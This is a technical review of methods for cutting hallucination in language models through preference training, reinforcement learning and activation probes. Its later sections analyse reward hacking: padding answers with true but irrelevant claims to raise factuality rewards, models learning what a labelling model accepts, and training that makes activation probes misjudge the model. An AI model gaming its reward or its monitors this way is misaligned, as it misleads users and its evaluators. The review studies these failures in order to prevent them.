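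The system has four probes. The first finds claims in the text, and the second estimates how likely each one is to be a hallucination. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes estimate whether a retraction or a correction succeeds, and their estimates become the reward.

A retraction only has to identify and withdraw the error. In one example, the model had written that the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. It then said it was not aware of such a case in 2005 and advised the reader to check. This counted as a success because the Commission blocked the merger in 2019. A correction must also supply the right information, which is harder, so Prasad and colleagues multiply the reward for retractions by 0.65 and adjust it during training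 to keep corrections at about 60% of the total.

The probes were trained on claims labelled using web searches. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and looked for evidence on each one twice. It labelled 65.5% as supported and 22.9% as not supported. The remaining 11.6% had too little evidence or conflicting verdicts. Prasad and colleagues count only the "not supported" claims as hallucinations.

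Reading the model's activations with probes worked better than asking the model for a grade. In one test, Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged hallucination, and either the probes or Gemma's grades from 1 to 10 helped select one. The selected response properly dealt with the error in about 34% of cases with the probes and 22% with Gemma's grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model hallucinate more.

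### What the 58% reduction measures

Prasad and colleagues report that their method makes Gemma 58% less likely to hallucinate. This figure is for the whole system, in which probes monitor the answer as the model writes it and the model's retractions and corrections go straight into the text. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 responses. The system finds the most common type and uses the response of that type that the probes score highest.

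The table shows the reduction for simpler setups. The figures marked "about" follow from the counts that Prasad and colleagues publish.

| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Trained model and probes, responses kept out of the text | 31% |
| Untrained model and probes, responses in the text | about 31% |
| Trained model and probes, responses in the text, one sample | about 57% |
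| The same, best of 32 samples | 58% |

Best-of-32 sampling adds only about one of the 58 percentage points, while inserting the responses into the text adds 35, because the model makes fewer false claims once its corrections of earlier ones appear in the text. Even the untrained model improves by about 31% with this system. Without probes or inserted text, the trained model improves by 10%.

The 58% reduction also depends on how Prasad and colleagues count false claims. The base model makes 17.5 per answer, and the full system's text still contains 9.6. From that, they subtract 3.1 that the model later retracts or corrects properly and add 0.9 true claims that it wrongly withdraws, which leaves 7.4. A reader would still see the 3.1 false claims, each followed by a retraction or correction.

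The 0.9 reflects a side effect of the training, which rewards only retractions and corrections. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained model stood by it in roughly 29–44% of cases, while the trained model almost never did. In one answer about the tax case *Eisner v. Macomber*, the trained model withdrew some invented details but also denied knowing of the case, which is a real US Supreme Court decision. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken response like this derailed the rest of the text.

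The trained model alone still made about 63 claims per answer, so the 10% reduction did not come from saying less. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the base model's 50.9% of the time, so overall quality seems unchanged. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and counted the hallucinations in the final test, so its errors could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

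### Whether probes still work after training

A model trained on a probe's score might learn to produce activations that the probe scores wrongly. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the base model during training. Afterwards, they used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, reading the activations of either the frozen copy or the trained model. The chosen response handled the error properly in about 55% of cases either way, so the reward probes still seemed to work.

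Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examine the problem more generally in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later paper from Goodfire. They distinguish two ways a probe can influence training. Training can make answers with good scores more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If gradients also pass through the probe, training can change the activations so that the same text gets a better score.

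The second route damaged the probe much more. When Fel and colleagues trained a model not to cheat on tasks, passing gradients through the score made the original probe much worse at detecting cheating, even though the model cheated less. A new linear probe could still detect the cheating. Without those gradients, the original probe remained largely reliable. In a separate experiment on harmful content, probing a frozen copy of the starting model reduced harmfulness more, for the same usefulness, than updating the probe throughout training.

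These results support the use of frozen probes in *Features as Rewards*, but Fel and colleagues did not test hallucination. Hallucination may also be harder to detect than harmful content, which is visible in the text, because a false claim that the model treats as true may look the same in its activations as a true one.

### Falsehoods that a model believes

If a model consistently makes the same false claim, a reward based on the model's own confidence treats that claim as true. Suppose 19 of a model's 20 answers call the pianist Lang Lang a violinist. FactTune-MC scores this claim 0.95, and the self-judging method may also give "violinist" 0.95 and "pianist" 0.05. If two biographies differ only on this point, training favours the wrong one and makes the model even less likely to write "pianist".

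A checker that uses Lang Lang's Wikipedia article would score the correct biography higher. If every sampled biography that names his instrument says "violinist", the model still can't learn the right one, because no answer in training says "pianist". But the checker can give a higher score to a biography that doesn't mention his instrument, while a reward based on confidence favours keeping the mistake.

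The methods that learn from outside labels are less exposed to this problem. A probe could learn, for example, that Gemma's precise citations are often invented, even when Gemma's confidence in them appears high. But it can use only signals present in the activations. With the full system, the probes caught 56% of hallucinations, and some of the 44% they missed may be errors in which the model had high confidence.

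Li and colleagues' checklist doesn't solve the problem either. Every item has been confirmed against Wikipedia, but the items all come from the base model's own answers, so a fact that the base model always gets wrong can never appear on the list. Their self-assessment module also seems to rate claims too highly. By the end of training, it gave the claims in the 14-billion-parameter model's answers an average probability of about 0.95 of being true, while external checkers supported between 35% and 70% of the model's claims on the test sets. That gap is large, even considering that the training and test prompts differ and that the module wasn't trained on claims with insufficient evidence, which the tests count as unsupported.

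Withdrawing a false claim was much easier for Gemma than correcting it. When Prasad and colleagues told the untrained model that a claim might be false, 69% of its retractions withdrew the right error, but only 15% of its corrections supplied the right information. Reinforcement learning improved both skills, but the model still had to draw its corrections from information it had already stored.

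### Cost and reach compared with retrieval

The four methods differ in how much outside knowledge they need and when they pay for it.

| Method | Outside knowledge used in preparation | Work for each new answer |
|---|---|---|
| FactTune-MC | None | 20 short answers per claim |
| Self-Alignment for Factuality | Known answers to about 82,000 questions | One true-or-false judgement per claim |
| Knowledge-Level Consistency RL | About 693,000 claims checked against Wikipedia (14B model) | Checklist comparison and one judgement per claim |
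| Features as Rewards | Nearly 5 million claims checked by web search | Probes and brief checks by the base model |

FactTune-MC needs no documents, but it still takes a fair amount of computation. At 26 claims per biography, scoring one biography takes 520 short answers, and scoring all 2,960 training biographies takes about 1.5 million. This is manageable for DPO but demanding for reinforcement learning.

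With parallel processing, Li and colleagues computed the Knowledge-Level Consistency RL reward in 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 for FACTSCORE and 10.9 for VERISCORE. The reward used about 1,500 input tokens, while VERISCORE used 334,000 and ran 33 searches. These figures exclude the earlier checking of claims against Wikipedia.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that their rewards cost $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, and that Gemini's web searches would have cost $344,064. This comparison leaves out the preparation, in which Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice each, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 retractions and corrections. At the same price of $35 per thousand searches, and assuming one search per request, this would add about $58,000. That would raise the cost of the first run from 1% to about 18% of the cost of using Gemini throughout, though later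 runs could reuse the probes.

Li and colleagues also compared their reward with FACTSCORE, which uses retrieval, by training the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on each. On LongWiki, the FACTSCORE reward produced higher precision (64.7% against 59.7%) but much lower recall (47.2% against 66.3%). Precision was almost equal on LongFact, and on a harder set of prompts it was higher with their own reward (38.3% against 35.1%). The difference in recall is weak evidence about retrieval, because the FACTSCORE reward had no term for coverage. The precision results suggest that a reward without live searches can compete with one that uses them, at least when the labels were derived from Wikipedia in advance.

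Internal scoring can in principle be used on subjects for which no good documents exist, which is one reason Tian and colleagues developed it. But the training text often barely covered these subjects, so the model knows little about them, and a confidence reward will mostly teach it to leave things out. The self-assessment module and the probes also learned from claims that Wikipedia or a web search could settle, and without documents it is hard to test whether their judgements still hold.

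## Preference training on factuality scores

The simplest way to train on factuality scores is to rank the answers by score and then discard the numbers, because DPO requires only a label for which of two answers is better. Tian and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FactTune. Most later methods follow it but change how researchers choose the pairs or how much text each label covers.

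### From ten biographies to 45 pairs

FactTune samples ten biographies of each person, with enough randomness that they differ, and scores each one. The FactTune-FS version uses the share of the biography's claims that the person's Wikipedia article supports, while the FactTune-MC version uses the model-confidence score described in the previous section. FactTune then compares every pair of biographies of the same person, marks the higher-scoring one as preferred, and drops ties.

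The training set has 296 people with ten biographies each, which form 45 pairs per person and at most 13,320 pairs in total. The medical set covers 150 conditions, with six questions about each and six answers per question. Six answers form 15 pairs, so this set gives at most 13,500 pairs.

These counts overstate how much information the model gets, because the 13,320 pairs contain only 2,960 different biographies, each of which appears in up to nine pairs. A biography that ranks fifth out of ten is the preferred text in five pairs and the rejected text in four, so training pushes its probability in both directions. DPO also ignores how far apart two scores are. Scores of 0.80 and 0.79 produce the same label as scores of 0.90 and 0.40, even though the checker's errors could easily reverse the order of the first pair.

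Before DPO, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all the answers, good and bad, which taught it the format. Llama-1-7B generated the answers in both datasets, so Llama-2 learned from biographies written by an older model.

### FactTune's results

The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2-7B on 59 people and 50 medical conditions outside the training set. A medical claim counted as correct only if it was also relevant to the question. The last row is Llama-2-Chat, the version Meta trained on human preferences.

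| | Biographies, correct / incorrect | Precision | Medical answers, correct / incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| FactTune-FS | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
| FactTune-MC | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 / 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 / 5.50 | 63.6% |

Training on Wikipedia-based scores added almost five correct claims to the biographies while their total number of claims grew by fewer than two, so the model mostly replaced false claims with true ones. Training on confidence scores removed about as many errors from the biographies but also a few correct claims. It barely improved Llama-1's medical answers, where precision rose from 63.0% to 64.2% and the number of incorrect claims increased slightly.

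The paper's headline result is that models trained with FactTune-FS had a 58% lower error rate than Llama-2-Chat for biographies and a 40% lower rate for medical answers. FactTune-FS helped much less when Tian and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-Chat itself, raising precision from 74.8% to 83.1% for biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% for medical answers. The second test is more realistic because most chatbots have already been through preference training. All the models had 7 billion parameters.

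Tian and colleagues used FACTSCORE both to produce the training labels and to measure these results, so they also hired people through Prolific to check answers by Llama-1 against the relevant Wikipedia article and count the facts and errors.

| | Before DPO | FactTune-FS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human raters | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies, FACTSCORE | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
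| Medical answers, human raters | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical answers, FACTSCORE | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

FACTSCORE rated the biographies about eight points too high both before and after training, so the human ratings confirmed the gain. For medical answers, it overstated the gain by almost ten points. The human check probably covered a small or unusual sample, because the automated scores for that sample differ from the main results, where Llama-1's medical precision rose by only 7.7 points. Even so, this is better evidence than most later studies offer, because people also checked the trained model's answers.

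Training also made the models' sentences simpler and more direct, with fewer casual phrases. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS as less conversational than the model before DPO on 77.5% of 40 prompts for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. One biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani corrects his birthplace from Mumbai to Aden, but describes his company and net worth before mentioning his birth. Another, of the film-maker Greta Gerwig, lists *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice and gives her a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

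### When more accurate answers make a model less accurate

It seems sensible to teach a model accuracy by training it on the most accurate answers available, even if it could not have written them unaided. Lin and colleagues tested this idea in a pilot study for FLAME. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies of 500 people, with and without retrieved documents. They then trained the model on different combinations of these biographies and tested it by having it write about 183 other people.

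| Model and training data | Precision | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pre-trained model with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on answers written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own answers ranked by FACTSCORE | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, answers written with documents preferred to own answers | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

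The answers written with documents were by far the most accurate, but training on them made the model worse. The damage was largest with DPO, after which the model made almost three incorrect claims for every correct one.

Experiments on short questions help explain this. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S had already learned. They asked it each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so a drop in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it had learned before fine-tuning.

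The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and training on unknown facts did little harm until the model had learned them. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% if training stopped at the best point and 25.8% if it continued until the model had memorized them all. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

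Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the results well. If K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set, then test accuracy in per cent is roughly

$$36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U$$

If half the training facts are unknown to the model, its predicted score is about 40.6% when it has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned them all. Learning unknown facts also hurt performance on unrelated types of question, so learning where an unfamiliar place is can make a model worse at naming a company's founder. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible mechanism from another study, in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

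Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. But Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short questions, used only supervised fine-tuning, and left DPO to future work.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that when a model can't work out the answer to a training example, it can still reduce its loss without memorizing anything, by learning what answers to such examples usually look like. In their account, the model then gives the same kind of answer to unfamiliar questions after training. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions, labeling the unfamiliar ones B half the time and C the other half. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

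A model trained on detailed biographies of people it has no information about can learn to write detailed biographies of others like them. This fits FLAME's pilot study, in which the model trained to prefer document-based answers made more claims than before but fewer correct ones.

Kang and colleagues found the same effect in reward models, which predict a score without looking anything up. They trained one on FACTSCORE labels for answers by GPT-3.5 and another on labels for answers by Llama-2-7B, the model they wanted to improve. GPT-3.5 could correctly state facts that Llama could not, so the first reward model learned to often give unfamiliar claims high scores. Llama's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the second learned to give such claims low scores. After reinforcement learning, the share of true claims in biographies was 53% with the first reward model and 64%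 with the second, compared with 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 54%, 80% and 45%, respectively.

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later repeated FLAME's result on a different dataset. It used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on pairs in which the model had seen a reference document only when writing the preferred answer. The share of correct sentences in the model's answers fell from 49.2% to 39.4%, while the total number of sentences more than doubled. The share rose to 77.5% with pairs written entirely without documents, and to 59.4% with answers from a different model, InternLM2-7B.

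Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts is the cause, rather than unfamiliar facts alone. Both could contribute, because a model can lower its DPO loss by copying any feature that separates the two groups of answers, including a more detailed style. Either way, it is safer to have the model write both answers in a pair under the same conditions.

### FLAME's recipe for general assistants

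FactTune trains a model for one kind of question, but an assistant also has to write stories and give advice. Lin and colleagues therefore first have the model decide whether each instruction calls for a factual answer. This separates requests like "Please give me a brief history of coffee" from ones like "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon".

FLAME then changes both stages of ordinary training. The supervised stage starts with 3,200 instructions and answers written by people. FLAME keeps the human answers to the non-factual instructions, but for each factual one it substitutes ten answers from the pre-trained model, which sees five similar instructions and their human answers as examples. The model thus learns the format of a good answer from people but keeps to facts it can already produce.

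In FLAME's DPO stage, the model writes four answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and grades them itself, from 1 to 5, on how well they follow the instruction. The best and worst answers form an instruction-following pair. If the instruction is factual, a checker also scores the answers against Wikipedia, and those with the highest and lowest scores form a separate factuality pair. FLAME discards the factuality pair if its answers' instruction-following grades differ by more than 0.5. The model then trains on both kinds of pair together.

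The table shows results for Llama-2-70B. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answers to those of the model with standard training, on 805 general instructions.

| | Biography precision | Correct / incorrect claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model with five example biographies | 53.1% | 15.3 / 13.5 | |
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1% |
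| Standard training (the same, plus instruction-following pairs) | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned on human answers, plus factuality pairs | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

Standard training lowered precision by almost 11 points from the pre-trained model, and FLAME recovered about half of that loss. FLAME made 6.5 fewer incorrect claims and slightly more correct ones per biography than standard training, without losing overall quality. Precision also rose by 7.1 and 6.0 points on two other sets of factual questions. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, standard training produced a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME produced a shorter one.

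Training on factuality pairs alone gave almost the same precision for biographies, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the result only 40.8% of the time. Sorting the instructions mattered too. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs for every instruction, precision rose slightly but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. (This comparison started from the model fine-tuned on human answers.)

Some apparent refinements did not help. Skipping sentences that contain nothing to check, such as "Of course.", lowered precision from 45.0% to 42.9%, probably because the model was poor at identifying them. Pairing only the best and worst answers gave 3,315 factuality pairs. Using every pair with a clear difference in factual score, much as FactTune does, raised that to 5,126 but left precision unchanged. Other groups have had trouble testing the recipe because, as Amatya and colleagues note, only the prompts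 are public.

### Labels for single sentences

Training on preferences between whole answers also rewards the mistakes in the better answer. In the example from the first section, the plainer biography of Yo-Yo Ma has five supported claims and one unsupported claim. If DPO uses it as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, training makes all six claims more likely. It also makes everything in the original less likely, including the correct statement that Ma was born in Paris.

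Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, address this with labels for individual sentences. They build on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on texts labeled good or bad instead of on preference pairs. KTO makes good texts more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to a reference model. FactAlign labels a whole answer good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence good only if the checker finds support for every claim in it. The sentence labels have twice the weight of the answer labels in the loss. After each of three rounds of training, the updated model writes new answers for the next round.

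| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 66.8 → 135.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 81.5 → 106.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 121.5 → 132.6 |

Gemma's F1@100 rose by almost 25 points mainly because its answers contained twice as many claims. Its precision barely changed, so the number of unsupported claims per answer must have risen from about 15 to about 28. The Llama-3 result is stronger evidence of reduced hallucination, since by the same calculation its unsupported claims per answer fell from about 34 to 29. But when Amatya and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 version, they measured a gain of only 2.7 points in F1@100, compared with the published 7.3.

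Huang and Chen also tested the parts of the method separately on Gemma. After one round of training, the model reached an F1@100 of 77.1 and precision of 78.4% with sentence labels, compared with 73.1 and 73.3% without them. Two further rounds with fresh answers raised F1@100 to 86.5, a larger gain than the sentence labels gave. Without ordinary preference data, the model often repeated itself, and its F1@100 after one round was 61.3, slightly lower than before training.

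Mask-DPO keeps DPO's pairs but leaves part of each answer out of the loss. The logarithm d(y) that DPO uses for a whole answer is the sum of the same quantity for its sentences, d(s). Mask-DPO counts only the true sentences in the preferred answer and only the false ones in the rejected answer:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{true } s\text{ in }y_w} d(s)\;-\sum_{\text{false } s\text{ in }y_l} d(s)\Big]\Big)$$

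For the two biographies of Ma, training would no longer reward the preferred version's false sentence or penalize true sentences in the rejected one. But the original biography states Ma's birthplace and the wrong birth year in the same sentence, so a sentence-level label would still penalize the birthplace. Sentences that mix true and false claims are common. The hidden sentences also remain in the text as context, so the model may learn to write a true sentence after a false one.

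Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions. A model called ANAH-v2 labelled each sentence in the answers for correctness, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed the preference pairs. The table shows ANAH-v2 and FACTSCORE results on 177 new questions, and FACTSCORE results on biographies.

| | New questions, ANAH-v2 | New questions, FACTSCORE | Biographies, FACTSCORE | Correct / incorrect claims per biography |
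|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.8 / 31.6 |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| DPO without masking | 68.4% | 23.4% | | |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.2 / 15.2 |

The 28-point gain was measured with ANAH-v2, the same model that labelled the training data. Measured with FACTSCORE, the gain on those questions is 6 points, and masking accounts for 2 points of it, compared with 9 under ANAH-v2. The two measures use different units and evidence, so their gains need not match, but the gap suggests that the trained model partly learned what ANAH-v2 accepts. Both measures rank the methods in the same order.

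For biographies, Mask-DPO halved the number of incorrect claims but also lost more than a quarter of the correct ones. Compared with FactTune, its precision is only 1.4 points higher, and its biographies contain about a quarter fewer correct claims. Someone who wants a detailed biography might reasonably prefer FactTune.

Training on a wider range of topics helped. With a third of the data, Gu and colleagues scored 69.0% using one question on each of 2,682 topics, and 65.0% using three questions on each of 894 topics. They argue that the training changes the model's stored knowledge as well as which answers it tends to give. Their evidence is that Mask-DPO still scored higher, 94.1% to 81.0%, when they picked the best of 256 answers from each model. But a model that had only learned to leave out doubtful statements could also score higher on this test, because the score is the share of sentences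 that are correct and does not reward detail.

### How length gets into the pairs

Shorter answers tend to be more precise because they leave out false claims and because precision tends to fall towards the end of an answer. Suppose 80% of the first ten claims in a biography are true and 60% of the next ten. The full biography has a precision of 0.70. A biography that stops after the same first ten claims scores 0.80 and becomes the preferred answer, although it reflects no greater knowledge or better choice of claims.

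If this happens in many pairs, DPO can lower its loss just by making the model stop sooner. Ordinary preference pairs usually make answers longer. In the FLAME experiments, instruction-following pairs made biographies 22% longer than supervised fine-tuning alone, while factuality pairs made them 5% shorter. Combining the two may therefore change average length little, even though each kind of pair affects it.

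Chen, Kulikov and colleagues deal with this when they select the pairs. They sample ten answers to each prompt, score them with VERISCORE, and pick the pair with the largest difference in precision that meets two conditions:

- The difference in precision is greater than 0.1.
- The length of the preferred answer is within 10% of the length of the rejected one.

A rejected answer with 400 words and a precision of 0.60 can be paired with an answer that has 370 words and a precision of 0.75, but not with one that has 250 words and a precision of 0.95. The first condition also removes many of the pairs whose order the checker's errors could reverse. If no pair meets both conditions, the prompt is not used. About 4,000 prompts yielded 3,700 pairs.

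Training started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was first fine-tuned on the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 other prompts. This stage also taught the model to reason before answering, and it had no length rule. The table shows averages over six sets of long-form questions. GPT-4o judged which answers were better overall.

| | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against base model |
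|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| After fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

Fine-tuning on the most precise answers cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, as one would expect if those answers were often short. DPO with matched lengths then raised the number above its original level and brought the total gain in precision to 22.8 points. This is good evidence that the model did not get its higher score by saying less, although the number of supported claims still fell on two of the six question sets.

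GPT-4o preferred the final model's answers to the base model's only 37.8% of the time, and the win rate was below 50% on all six sets. The fine-tuned model had been about level with the base model before DPO, so the drop came with DPO. This is probably because Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the preference pairs by precision and length alone, so the training did not penalize true statements that failed to answer the question.

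The results on Factory-Hard, the hardest set, support the same conclusion. Supported claims rose from 7.8 to 16.4 per answer, although the training gave the model no documents to learn from. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 30.1% of the time, the lowest figure of the six. Some of the additional claims were probably filler. FLAME may have avoided this problem by excluding pairs with very different instruction-following grades, but its precision also improved much less.

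## Graded rewards in reinforcement learning, and how models exploit them

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning scores answers from the current model, so training can correct the mistakes the model makes now. This also amplifies flaws in the reward. If one answer in a thousand scores well for a bad reason, training makes such answers more likely, so more of them appear in later batches and are rewarded again.

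Unlike DPO, GRPO uses the size of each score, so a small change to the reward formula can change what the model learns.

### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed thousands of questions where accuracy matters. They first tried to pick these out of real conversations, but a language model couldn't identify them reliably, so they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, using real user questions and fact-seeking ones as examples. One is about how saltwater intrusion barriers protect freshwater near the coast.

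For each question, the model writes four responses, each with a chain of thought followed by a final answer. A response that breaks this format earns −1. Otherwise, VERISCORE checks the final answer and the reward is

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu J$$

As before, S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 if not. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes the reference answer and acts as the judge. The weight λ controls how much detail counts, and μ controls how much the judge's preference counts.

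The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The added 1 also makes longer answers score higher at equal precision. An answer with a single supported claim scores 0.50, while one with 30 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.59, so a model can't earn a high reward by stating one safe fact and stopping. This effect fades quickly as the number of claims grows, and ten supported claims out of ten already score 0.91.

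### Which claims are worth adding

Suppose a model adds one more claim to an answer, and the checker will accept it with probability *p*. If *q* is the answer's current score, S/(T + 1), the expected change in the first term is

$$\frac{S+p}{T+2}-\frac{S}{T+1}=\frac{p-q}{T+2}$$

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected score only if the claim's chance of acceptance, *p*, is greater than the answer's current score, *q*. An answer with 6 of 10 claims supported scores 0.545, so adding a claim with an 80% chance of acceptance raises its expected score by about 0.02. An answer with 18 of 20 claims supported scores 0.857, so adding the same claim lowers its expected score slightly. The reward therefore gives the model a stronger incentive to leave out claims that are probably true when the rest of the answer is more accurate.

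The loss of detail can be large. For example, a model might be able to make ten claims that the checker would accept 95% of the time and ten more that it would accept 80% of the time. Its expected score is 9.5/11, or 0.864, with only the first ten and 17.5/21, or 0.833, with all twenty. The shorter answer earns the higher reward, even though the other ten claims would add an average of eight supported statements and two unsupported ones, a trade many readers would accept.

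The value of *p* depends on the checker. If a web search finds evidence for a true but obscure claim only half the time, that claim is worth adding only while the answer scores below 0.5. A commonplace claim that dozens of pages repeat is almost always worth adding.

The detail term loosens this rule. For the answer with 18 of 20 claims supported, a new claim needs an acceptance probability above 0.857 if λ is 0, above 0.848 if λ is 0.01, and above 0.770 if λ is 0.1. These figures use the natural logarithm.

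### How padding earns more than correcting errors

Neither of the first two terms depends on whether a claim helps answer the question. The table shows how four versions of an answer score on the first term.

| Version of the answer | Supported / all claims | First term |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 / 10 | 0.545 |
| Two of the four errors corrected | 8 / 10 | 0.727 |
| Ten true but irrelevant claims added | 16 / 20 | 0.762 |
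| All four errors removed | 6 / 6 | 0.857 |

Adding ten filler claims raises the reward more than correcting half of the errors, even though it leaves every error in place. Padding is also easier, because the model needs only safe statements, whereas it needs the right fact to correct an error and some sign that a claim is wrong to remove it.

The judge's preference can outweigh this, but not if the answer contains enough padding. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set μ to 0.1. If the judge prefers the version with two corrections over the reference answer, but doesn't prefer the padded version over it, the corrected version earns 0.827, more than the padded one. With twenty filler claims instead of ten, the padded version earns 0.839 and again scores higher.

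Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this behavior in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were "not readily available". It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail, even though it left out what Wildes is best known for, defending John Lennon against deportation.

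The reward provides little incentive to answer only "I don't know", because an answer with no claims scores zero on the first two terms, the same as an answer in which every claim is unsupported.

### Results with and without each part

The main model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward has no separate detail term. The table compares this model with the base model. The win rate again comes from GPT-4o, a much stronger judge than the one used in training.

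| Question set | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
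| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO had already reached almost the same precision, but with a win rate of 37.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved on DPO mainly in the overall quality of the answers, and it also added some detail. Factory-Hard is the only set where GPT-4o preferred the base model, and it is also where the number of supported claims grew most. That pattern is consistent with some of the new claims being filler.

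Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained models with different weights. The figures are averages over the six sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
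| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows resemble the padding example. Adding the detail term gave each answer 8.3 more supported claims and hardly changed the number of unsupported ones, so precision rose by almost five points without any reduction in errors. On factual measures alone, this would have been Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' best model. But GPT-4o rated its output worse, and the researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

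Adding the judge's preference to the reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, and lowered precision by only 1.6 points and supported claims by only one per answer. This is strong evidence that the added term helps, but it doesn't make the reward safe. With λ at 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the base model, and the win rate dropped below 50% again.

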